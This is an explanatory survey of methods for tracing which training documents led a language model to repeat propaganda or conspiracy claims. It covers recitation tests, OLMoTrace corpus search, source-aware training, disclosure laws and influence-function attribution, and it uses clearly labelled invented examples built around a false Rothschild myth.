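The recitation also doesn't show how the model would answer a question about the laboratories. A base model given the start of an RT article continues in RT's voice, just as it would continue a fact-check in the fact-checker's. DFRLab does not report asking the model directly about the laboratories. It also gives no success rate across a larger set of RT articles, so this one case cannot show how much of RT's output the model memorized.

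### Archived but not recited

Doppelgänger is a long-running Russian influence operation. Common Crawl collected nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites, Reliable Russian News, during 2023, but in its audit DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. DFRLab concludes that a page in Common Crawl does not necessarily reach a model's training data.

That is true in general, because developers filter what they take from the archive. Meta removed websites that it had ranked as harmful and tried classifiers to select high-quality text, and either step could have excluded the Doppelgänger site. Other developers block specific propaganda sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual European model, reports that its developers excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language pages on some topics because Russian law suppresses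 opposing views.

But the failed completions are weak evidence that Meta filtered out this particular site. Meta tested how often the 405-billion-parameter base model could recite passages that were certainly in its training data. The average was 1.13% for English passages of 50 tokens and 3.91% for passages of 1,000 tokens in all languages. Suppose that the Doppelgänger articles had all been in the corpus, that DFRLab tried 50 of them, and that each had an independent 1.13% chance of success. The chance of 50 failures would be

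$$(1 - 0.0113)^{50} \approx 0.57$$

A complete failure would thus be the likelier outcome even if Llama had trained on every article.

The explanation is firmer for Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names. Its websites load their articles with JavaScript, which runs in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run it. DFRLab opened several of the archived pages and found no article text. A model could not have learned the articles from those pages, so the evidence for the cause is in the archive and does not depend on a failed completion.

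The same quirk lets the crawler collect paywalled newspaper articles. Many newspapers send the whole article to the browser and then use a script to check whether the reader has a subscription. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* explains that the crawler never runs this check, so it captures the full text.

Site owners can also opt out of crawling. Li and colleagues sorted state-funded or state-run media into editorially independent outlets, such as the BBC, and government-controlled ones, such as RT. The controlled outlets' share of state-media pages in FineWeb's English crawls rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mainly from independent outlets opting out, while the number of pages from controlled outlets changed far less. Both kinds of state media together made up only 0.19% of all pages in 2025.

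Some Glassbridge sites also carry paid press releases in ordinary HTML, which Common Crawl can capture. Llama reproduced almost word for word a release in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN announced a documentary about the Iraq War. It could also give the telephone numbers and web addresses of companies named in other releases. But the CGTN announcement had appeared on PR Newswire, a commercial service that distributes press releases widely, so the model could have learned it there rather than from Glassbridge.

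### Learning that the test misses

A researcher can fail to extract memorized text from a model by starting the prompt in the wrong place. Xu and colleagues found that recall dropped sharply when the prompt began partway through a training sequence instead of at its first token. Outsiders rarely know where those sequences began, so Cooper and colleagues moved through each book ten characters at a time and tested a new passage at every step. This is far more thorough than trying an article's opening sentence once.

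Some developers also train their models in ways that prevent recitation. The Apertus team left some tokens out of the training signal so that the model was never trained to predict a passage in full. The team inserted extracts from old books into the training data up to 128 times, yet the models' continuations were no closer to the originals than unrelated texts were. The exceptions were famous works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. Copies of these on the web differ slightly in spacing and line breaks, so the method skipped different tokens in different copies, and the model could learn the whole text from the copies combined. The *Protocols*, which circulates in many versions, could be memorized in the same way.

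More sensitive measures can detect training texts that a model cannot recite. Wei and colleagues inserted some Wikipedia passages into their models' training data, left out similar ones, and compared how well the models predicted each set. With four copies of each inserted passage, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus predicted the inserted passages measurably better, but differences in recitation appeared only at 16 copies. This comparison requires similar texts that the model certainly did not see, which are hard to collect when its training data is secret.

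Rewording poses a deeper problem for tracing conspiracy theories. Wei and colleagues trained another set of models on invented biographies, with several differently worded versions for each person instead of exact copies. The models could still supply the personal details. When the prompt contained only a name, the 8-billion-parameter model answered more accurately after training on many rewordings than after training on many identical copies. People also repeat the myth of a Jewish plot in many different wordings, so a model could learn it thoroughly and still fail a completion test on every page it learned from.

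## Searching the training corpus for the text behind an answer

A recitation test starts with a text that the researcher already suspects was in the training data. A corpus search instead starts with what the model wrote and looks for the same words in that data. Outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes the corpus.

### How OLMoTrace works

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool that the Allen Institute (Ai2) built for its own models. The tool highlights the parts of an answer that occur word for word in the model's training data and shows the documents that contain them. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, from both pretraining and post-training. In a test on 98 conversations, the search took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

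Reading the whole corpus for every answer would take far too long, so the team built an index in advance. The index lists every position in the corpus, sorted like a dictionary by the text that starts there, so all the places where the phrase "the moon landing was" begins are next to each other. To look up a phrase, the software goes to the middle of the list, works out which half the phrase belongs in, and repeats the process on that half. This takes about 40 steps in a corpus of this size.

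Tracing an answer has five steps:

1. *Find the longest matches.* For each token in the answer, the software looks up all the text from that token to the end. The corpus almost never contains the whole of it, but the entries just before and after its place in the list share the longest possible opening with it. That opening is the longest match starting at that token. The software drops matches that lie inside longer ones, and it does not let a match run past a period or a line break.
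2. *Keep the most distinctive ones.* The software multiplies together how common each token $t_i$ of a match is in the training data:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i)$$

Long matches with rare words have the lowest scores. The software keeps the lowest-scoring matches, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 for an answer of average length. It then retrieves up to ten passages for each match, choosing at random if there are more. Next, it joins overlapping matches into one highlight and combines passages from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents by how many words they share with the user's question and the whole answer, giving rarer words more weight, and marks higher-ranked documents with stronger colors.

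The user can then open a document, read 500 tokens of context, and in most cases find the address of the original web page.

The tool covers only Ai2's models. According to Ai2, it worked with OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and the smaller OLMoE at its launch in April 2025. Ai2 added Olmo 3 in November 2025, in an announcement that Willison quotes. Ai2 did not mention the tool when it released Olmicro, a suite of five small research models, in November 2026. The core software is open source and would work for any model, but running it requires the model's full training data.

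### What a match means

An invented example shows how little a match can prove. Suppose a user asks an Olmo model who controls the world's money, and it replies, "In fact, the Rothschild family secretly owns nearly every central bank in the world." OLMoTrace highlights everything after "In fact" and lists three documents:

- A conspiracy blogger tells readers to wake up, because "the Rothschild family secretly owns nearly every central bank in the world".
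- A local newspaper reports that a speaker at a rally said "the Rothschild family secretly owns nearly every central bank in the world".
- A fact-checker writes, "It is false that the Rothschild family secretly owns nearly every central bank in the world."

The blog, the newspaper and the fact-check all contain the same run of tokens, so the search treats them alike. The ranking might put the fact-check first, because a long article about central banks shares many words with the question and answer. Only the blog is a supporting document, since the newspaper merely mentions the claim and the fact-check denies it. The user has to read all three to find this out.

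Suppose the model had instead answered, "Most of the world's central banks are in the hands of one dynasty, the Rothschilds." The claim is the same, but no document contains this sentence, so the search finds no match for the whole sentence. It would still highlight something, because step 2 keeps a fixed share of the matches, however poor. The user might see "most of the world's central banks" highlighted next to pages about interest rates.

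The same model could give both answers, probably drawing on the same things it learned about the Rothschilds in training. Yet the search returns three documents for one answer and none for the other. If the corpus also contains 2,000 forum posts that repeat the story in different words, the model may have learned it mainly from them. Removing the blog would then change very little, and the search would never return the forum posts.

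Liu, Blanton and colleagues similarly warn that users should not read the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it. Ai2 promised more when it announced Olmo 3, telling users they could see "not only what the model is doing, but why". A word-for-word match shows that the text is in the training data, but it does not show that the model's output depended on it.

In the team's own quality check, GPT-4o judged 63.3% of the top-ranked documents and 55.1% of the top five to be relevant under the final settings. A human expert who rated results from an earlier version gave 63.0% and 46.2%. But under the scoring guide, a document only has to be on the same topic as the question and answer, so a page that debunks the answer could receive full marks.

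Rewording also defeats OLMoTrace in practice. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables, which doesn't change what a program does. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on 7-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point measure of how highly each method ranked the true source. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many other documents also contained.

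Matches can also fall on the parts of an answer that matter least. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on moral judgments by OLMo 2 32B. Of the tokens that matched the training data, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and about 1% in its decision. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would account for much of the difference. A false claim can be just as short, so most of the matches might fall on the ordinary sentences around it.

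A failed search can be more informative than a successful one. The index covers all of the model's training data, so if a long sentence has no match, the model did not copy it word for word. In Levy and colleagues' terms, the sentence is then generalized or hallucinated rather than memorized. A different capital letter or comma is enough to break a match, so it is still worth searching for small variations.

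### Finding the right article among decoys

Testing a search method properly requires answers whose true source is known, which real web text rarely provides. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) therefore had three language models write 3,537 Wikipedia-style articles about people, places and ideas that do not exist. They removed near-duplicates and any title that seemed real, then continued training nine open models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters each, on these articles and rewritten versions of them.

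The rewritten versions make the search harder. A paraphrase keeps an article's facts but changes the wording. Another version hides the facts in an article on an unrelated subject, for example in a footnote or a figure caption. Decoys keep the topic and most of the wording but delete or change the facts needed to answer the test questions. A method that looks only for similar text tends to rank the decoys highly.

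The researchers wrote five questions for each article, with answers of at most five words, and kept the questions out of the training data. After a model answered, each search method ranked the documents by how likely they were to be the source. A method succeeded if its top ten included the original article or a version that kept the facts. The researchers also disguised the questions by swapping words according to a code, wrapping the question in a role-play, surrounding it with irrelevant text, or asking it indirectly.

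The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the nine models. The text search column uses whichever of 11 standard methods did best for each model and type of question.

| Type of question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Swapped words | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
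| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

SteerFuse combines text similarity with a comparison between the model's internal activity on a document and its activity on the words of its answer. It needs no training of its own. The researchers trained ScoringModel, a small neural network, on pairs of answers and correct documents, with the decoys as examples of wrong documents. When tested on articles left out of its training, it beat the best text search in 41 of 45 combinations of model and question type.

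The text search column is generous, because an auditor would not know in advance which of the 11 methods to use. For plain questions to one model, Qwen3-8B, the success rates of the ten main variants were:

| Text search method | Answer only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| MinHash (word overlap) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| SBERT-MiniLM | 28.4 | 39.7 |
| SBERT-MPNet | 25.5 | 38.1 |
| BGE-base | 30.8 | 43.1 |
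| Contriever | 32.4 | 30.1 |

All the methods except MinHash compare meaning instead of exact words. The remaining method, a similar one that the researchers adapted to their articles, scored 17.4. On the same questions, SteerFuse scored 76.4 and ScoringModel scored 78.1.

MinHash never exceeded 1% for any model. OLMoTrace might do better, though Li and colleagues did not test it. MinHash measures how much of their overall wording two texts share, and a five-word answer shares almost nothing with an article of several hundred words. OLMoTrace looks for the longest matching run of words, so it could at least find a rare name.

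A person can easily read ten candidate documents, but picking out a single source is harder. ScoringModel ranked a correct document first for 40% to 60% of answers to plain questions, depending on the model, and for at most about 12% of answers to indirect questions.

Tracing a real conspiracy theory would be much harder still. The invented facts occur only in one article and its rewritten versions, so the documents that support a correct answer are almost certainly the ones the model learned it from. A claim about the Rothschilds may have thousands of supporting documents, and the search would have to cover billions of pages instead of a few thousand articles. Even for their own benchmark, the researchers caution that a high rank does not prove that a document caused an answer.

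### Teaching a model to name its sources

In another approach, source-aware training, developers attach an identifier to each training document and teach the model to give the identifier along with its answer. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried this with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 100,000 short documents about invented people. They trained the model on all the documents, used questions about half of them to teach it to cite, and tested it on the other half.

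When the model answered a test question correctly, the first document it named was the right one 47.3% of the time. To reach this rate, the researchers had to repeat each document's identifier after every sentence, which lengthened the training text by about 80%. Putting the identifier only at the beginning or end of a document worked poorly unless the model also recited the rest of the document before citing it.

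Khalifa and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. Each fact appeared in only one document, apart from reshuffled copies, so the model never had to choose among many sources for the same claim. They suggest that developers could save money by attaching identifiers only to reliable sources such as Wikipedia. That would help users check true answers, but it would leave out the pages that someone tracing a conspiracy theory wants to find.

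Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved on to real text from Wikipedia, Common Crawl and scientific papers, along with some invented documents. They used document titles as identifiers. When they only added the title to the end of each document, just 2.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations were correct on questions about the scientific papers. They then generated questions and answers that restated the facts in many ways and named their sources, which made the training text about seven times as long. The share of correct citations rose to 32.6% for the scientific papers and 29.3% for the Common Crawl pages.

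About two-thirds of the citations were still wrong. The original collection had only 390 million tokens, roughly one twelve-thousandth of what OLMoTrace searches. For the Common Crawl questions, a citation counted as correct if the cited page supported the statement, even though the model could have learned the claim elsewhere.

Naming a whole dataset is easier. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to name the dataset behind an answer when the prompt begins with a special marker. They argue that a model's behavior usually comes from a whole body of text rather than single examples. With five post-training datasets to choose from, the models named the correct one about 96% of the time.

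But the datasets were very different, including medical advice, questions about invented authors and tests of common misconceptions. A separate small classifier given only the text scored about 98%. So the models may partly be recognizing an answer's subject, which would not help to separate two websites that promote the same myth. Mo and colleagues did not try the method in pretraining, which includes most of the conspiracy text that models are trained on.

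Some developers can already record sources during pretraining with little extra computation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each page's web address before its text. Adding an address to a prompt can then steer the model toward that source's style. This trains the model to predict text from a known source, but not to identify the source of a given text, which tracing a claim requires.

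### What outsiders can check when the corpus is closed

The public cannot use any of these methods on the best-known commercial chatbots. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that developers often conceal their training data, partly to protect their business. Outsiders can search Common Crawl instead, but a page they find there may not be in a given model's training data. Two laws now require developers to publish some information about their data.

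Huang and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training". In the European Commission's template for this summary, issued in July 2025, developers name large public datasets and list the website domains that supplied the most scraped text. Most companies must list the top 10% of domains, but smaller ones can list the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is fewer.

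Such a list could help find extremist websites. Stormfront's rank in C4, for example, would put it in the top 10% of domains but not among the top 1,000. The list would not show which Stormfront pages the developer used, or how many. It also covers only websites that the company crawled itself or had others crawl for it. A developer that took its pages from Common Crawl could apparently name that archive as a dataset and list no domains from it.

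This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies that break it since August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Meta released Llama 3.1, the model that recited RT's article, in 2024, so Meta does not yet have to publish a summary for it.

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. The law applies to generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and offer to Californians. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary covers matters such as the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected the data, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. The law does not require developers to list the websites the data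 came from, and it sets no penalty of its own. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in December 2025, arguing among other things that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

Neither law requires developers to identify individual documents, so an outsider who reads both summaries cannot check whether a particular blog post or edition of the *Protocols* was in a model's training data.

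Voluntary records currently stop at the same level. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project that gives developers a standard, machine-readable format for listing a model's training datasets, with each one's token count and share of the total. Developers can mark the list as complete, partial or undisclosed. The project does not check whether the entries are true, but a public record in a standard format makes it easier for others to do so.

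## Estimating which documents influenced an answer

Leave-one-out retraining directly tests whether an answer depended on a document, which a corpus search cannot do. A developer deletes the document, retrains the model from scratch, and compares how probable the answer is under the original and retrained models.

Testing a whole corpus this way is not feasible. Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, has about 1.26 billion unique documents (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026, *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*). With a separate 47-day training run for each document, testing them all on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would take about 160 million years.

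Measuring a document's influence takes more computation because training runs differ by chance. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes an experiment with a small network trained on data about concrete. Outputs varied so much from run to run that the estimated and actual effects of deleting single examples had a correlation close to zero. The effects were real, but they appeared only in averages over a very large number of runs.

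### The influence-function shortcut

Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. The derivation below follows *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026).

Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $z_1, \dots, z_N$ the training documents. The loss $\ell(z,\theta)$ is high when the model predicts document $z$ badly, and training is a search for the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss. Let $f(\theta)$ be the loss on the answer under investigation. This is minus the logarithm of the answer's probability under the model, so a higher $f$ means a less likely answer.

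Now give one document $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)\right]$$

Each document already has a weight of $1/N$, so setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes $z$ from the data.

At the minimum, the expression in brackets has a slope of zero for every parameter. A change in $\epsilon$ upsets this balance, and the parameters have to shift until the slope is zero again. Differentiating the zero-slope condition gives the size of the shift:

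$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta) = 0 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta)$ lists the slope of the document's loss for each parameter. The Hessian $H$ is a square table of second derivatives, which give the rate at which the slopes of the average loss change as the parameters move. Removing the document thus shifts the parameters by about $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the answer's loss gives the estimated effect on the answer:

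$$I(z) = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive score means that the answer would be less likely without the document.

Take a model with only two parameters, trained on 100 documents. Asked who owns the world's central banks, it gives the answer "the Rothschilds" a probability of 20%. Suppose that

$$\nabla f = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix} \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

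and that a blog post has the gradient $(0, 4)$. Its score is

$$I = \frac{1}{100}\left(2 \times \tfrac14 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 \times 4\right) = 0.04$$

A rise of 0.04 in the loss multiplies the probability by $e^{-0.04}$, which lowers it from 20% to 19.2%. The table compares the blog post with two other documents.

| Document | Gradient | Product of gradients, ignoring $H$ | Influence score | Probability after removal |
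|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | (3, 0) | 6 | 0.015 | 19.7% |
| Blog post | (0, 4) | 4 | 0.040 | 19.2% |
| Fact-check | (0, −2) | −2 | −0.020 | 20.4% |

Without the Hessian, the forum post would rank first. But the average loss has four times as much curvature in the first parameter as in the second, so the rest of the data keeps the first parameter nearly fixed when the forum post is deleted. The fact-check has a negative score because the false answer would be slightly more likely without it. Real fact-checks may not have negative scores, since one that repeats the myth at length could have a gradient much like the blog post's.

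The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum, with the loss curving upward in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate both assumptions. The standard fixes make the formula estimate something other than the effect of leaving a document out. The Hessian is also far too large to use directly. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it would have 64 billion billion entries.

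### Scaling up to a pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, made influence estimates feasible for a whole pretraining corpus. Earlier studies of models with billions of parameters had searched small samples of the training data for the sources of fewer than 100 answers. Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, which has 160 billion tokens by their count, and scored every passage for each of 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in.

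TrackStar computes the gradient for each passage and divides each number in it by that parameter's typical gradient size, so that a few parameters with large gradients do not dominate. A random projection then compresses each gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving how similar the gradients are to each other. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes, but the team had to compute them only once for all the questions.

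TrackStar replaces the Hessian with a much smaller matrix calculated from the compressed gradients. This matrix includes gradients from the test questions, which reduces the weight of anything the questions have in common, such as the words "is located in the following country". Finally, TrackStar scales every gradient to the same length, because long and irrelevant passages tended to rank highest without this step.

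Without these last two corrections, only 1.5% of questions had a passage stating the fact among their top ten. Scaling the gradients raised the figure to 39.3%, and adding the matrix raised it to 51.5%.

To measure influence, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the answer rose. The table gives the average rise for the top ten passages.

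| Method | Questions with a stating passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (similarity of meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

The gap between support and influence was large. TrackStar's passages had over 2.5 times as much effect on the model as those from keyword search. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences labeled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

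Some of TrackStar's choices make sense on reflection. When the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the name alone. Other choices look like noise. For a question about the city where Cadillac began, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics.

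The extra training step is an imperfect test of influence because it measures what a passage would add to a finished model. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, training on that passage again may add little or nothing. Chang and colleagues suspect that this happened with the most common facts, and it could equally happen with a famous myth.

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compressed the gradients further and applied their method to a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus. They searched only 3.8 million post-training examples, about one-hundredth the number of C4 passages.

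### Why the gap matters for blaming a source

Suppose an investigator runs TrackStar on the answer about the Rothschilds and the top result is a banking museum's history of the family. The page mentions the Rothschilds and central banks in almost every paragraph, so it may well have made the answer more likely. But the page never states the antisemitic myth, so it would be unfair to say that the museum taught it to the model. A blog that does state the myth might rank far down the list. To blame a source, the investigator needs evidence that the model depended on it and that it affirms the claim, and a high influence score provides at most the first.

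Some false answers may not come from any document that states them. Chang and colleagues took 1,592 questions that their model got wrong and searched for passages behind its answers. For 28.5% of the answers, they found at least one passage that stated the same thing, but many of those answers turned out to be correct. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key listed him as a comedian. Far more of the retrieved passages mentioned only one of the names involved, which suggests that the model was often guessing from partial information.

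Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence scores against the results of retraining. They trained one model on English Wikipedia and another on a copy without the sentences most relevant to a set of facts, then kept the 261 facts that only the first model had learned. They had good reason to think that the first model had learned these facts from the removed sentences. They did the same with a collection of openly licensed text, which gave them 52 facts.

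The highest-scoring sentences seldom mentioned both names needed to state the fact, such as Paris and France. Of the ten sentences ranked highest for a fact, on average at most 26% mentioned both names for the Wikipedia model, and at most 35% for the other model. With one of the three methods, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the names. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because scaling all gradients to the same length gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

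Single-name sentences may really have helped, since a model that often sees "Paris" is more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about a capital. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) also retrained models on edited data and concluded that existing ways of finding the relevant documents do not fully explain what a model knows. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in influence scores could lead to "unwarranted blame". Their models were small, and they trained only one for each condition.

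### A thousand documents with the same myth

Repetition creates a different problem, which would remain even if the estimates were perfect. Suppose that 1,000 documents carry the Rothschild myth, and that the share of answers in which the model affirms it depends on the number $n$ that were in its training data:

$$p(n) = 60\% \times \frac{n}{n+20}$$

The curve is invented, but its shape is plausible if the model learns most from the first few documents and later ones mainly repeat them.

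| Documents in training | Answers that affirm the myth |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.8% |
| 999 | 58.8% |
| 500 | 57.7% |
| 100 | 50.0% |
| 20 | 30.0% |
| 0 | 0% |

Removing any one of the 1,000 documents lowers the rate at which the model affirms the myth by about 0.001 percentage points, so an investigator who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. These individual effects add up to only 1.2 points, but removing all the documents together lowers the rate by 58.8 points, about 50 times as much. Removing 900 of them would also achieve little, since the model would still affirm the myth half the time.

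*Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that deleting one example removes only the information unique to it, and a single retelling of a widespread myth contains almost no unique information.

Researchers usually estimate a group's influence by adding up the scores of its members. Heo and colleagues show that this underestimates the effect of removing a group of similar examples, and they add a term for each pair of examples in the group. The term is positive when two examples push the model in similar directions. The correction is tiny for a single document, but it can become large for a group of 1,000 because the pairwise sum has a million entries.

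In tests on six combinations of dataset and small model, the corrected estimates matched the results of retraining much better than the simple sums did. Heo and colleagues also used their method to choose training examples for an 8-billion-parameter language model, but that experiment did not test how well the method predicts the effect of removing a group from pretraining.

### Tests on invented facts

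Redundant documents also make it harder for influence methods to identify which documents influenced an answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) measured this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by teaching a 4-billion-parameter model made-up facts. In one task, the model learned new functions that always return the same value.

For each fact, the researchers varied the number of differently worded documents from 1 to 50. In some tests they also added distractors, which used the same format as the test question but described an irrelevant function. For a fact with 50 documents, a method's score was the share of those documents that it ranked in its top 50.

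TRAK, a popular influence method, scored about 0.9 with one document per fact but below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian differently, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. Keyword search did well throughout because the invented function names gave it distinctive words to match.

Yu and colleagues found that the evidence was usually in a few tokens of each document, and that the methods averaged it together with everything else. The loss function made this worse. For a token that the model predicts with probability $p$, the usual loss is $-\log p$, and an alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Their gradients are related by

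$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

If the model has learned a fact so well that it predicts the key word with 99% confidence, the usual gradient is only one-hundredth as large as the gradient of the log-odds. The words that state the fact can therefore add almost nothing to the document's score. In one example, switching to log-odds moved a document that taught the answer from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th.

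The researchers also counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, the two changes raised the average scores of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. The scoring may therefore explain some of the gap that Chang and colleagues found between support and influence, since TrackStar uses the usual loss and adds up the scores of all the tokens in a passage.

Using log-odds also helped on a test with real facts, in which Yu and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. Accuracy dropped by 40% when TRAK used log-odds to choose the documents, compared with 8% before. However, every answer in the invented tasks was a single token, and the model learned the facts in a short run of fine-tuning. A conspiracy claim takes a whole sentence and appears in many forms throughout pretraining.

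### Scoring groups instead of documents

A group of documents has a larger effect on an answer than a single document, so the effect is easier to distinguish from chance. Measuring a group's influence also fits the question better when a myth appears in thousands of places. Scores for single documents may apply only to one training run.

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) showed this with small models that learned arithmetic from web text and four kinds of exercises. Its method follows a document's effect through the actual training steps. Over stretches of 100 steps, the method's predictions agreed closely with retraining, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 for the larger model. Over a full run of a smaller model, the correlation was only about 0.2.

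Changing the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm almost completely changed the ranking of individual blocks of text. The correlation between rankings was never above 0.09. However, the same kinds of exercises kept appearing among the blocks with the strongest effects. By analogy, a blog post might rank first for an antisemitic answer in one training run and far from the top in the next, even though the developer used the same documents in both.

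Averaging the scores in a group can still hide the group's effect. Worked examples had an average score near zero because some blocks helped the model and others harmed it at that point in training. But when Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of text at random. This was partly because the worked examples had the same format as the test.

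The choice of group therefore matters, because a group like "pages about the Rothschilds" would mix propaganda with debunkings, and their effects could cancel out. An investigator would do better to compare pages that affirm the myth with pages that only mention it.

### Mapping abilities to regions of Dolma 3

Matlin and colleagues at Georgia Tech, the research group EleutherAI and other institutions applied group scores to Dolma 3, a real pretraining corpus. They sorted its web documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gave 576 regions, such as questions and answers about social life. They then sampled 5.7 million of these documents and used TrackStar to estimate how much each one contributed to four abilities of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They averaged the scores within each region because they considered single-document scores too unreliable to interpret.

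The 576 regions had a different pattern of scores for the test of social reasoning, which has questions about everyday situations, than for the other three tests. The social reasoning scores had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those for science reasoning, scientific knowledge and knowledge of the social sciences, while the scores for those three tests had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with each other. The region with the highest score for social reasoning was customer support text about literature, which contains many short, conversational documents.

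To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents and is meant to preserve its other abilities. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) had already used it to measure the influence of whole datasets, unlearning one at a time and testing what the model could no longer do. Matlin and colleagues unlearned the highest-scoring documents in each topic and compared the damage with the effect of unlearning random documents in the same topic.

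*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), the conference version of the study, reports the median extra loss of accuracy from unlearning the high-scoring documents:

| Ability | Extra loss, in percentage points | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Scientific knowledge | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Knowledge of the social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
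| Science reasoning | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The check clearly supported the scores for one of the four abilities. For science reasoning, unlearning the documents scored as influential did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. The check also compares documents only within a topic, so it tests their ranking in that topic more than it tests the map of the whole corpus.

Unlearning documents differs from never having trained on them. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note in a later paper, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, that suppressed behavior can return when a model trains on unrelated facts, and that unlearning can damage related knowledge. If a model stopped affirming the Rothschild myth after unlearning a set of forum posts, it might have lost the myth itself or only the tendency to mention it.

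### What attribution is good for

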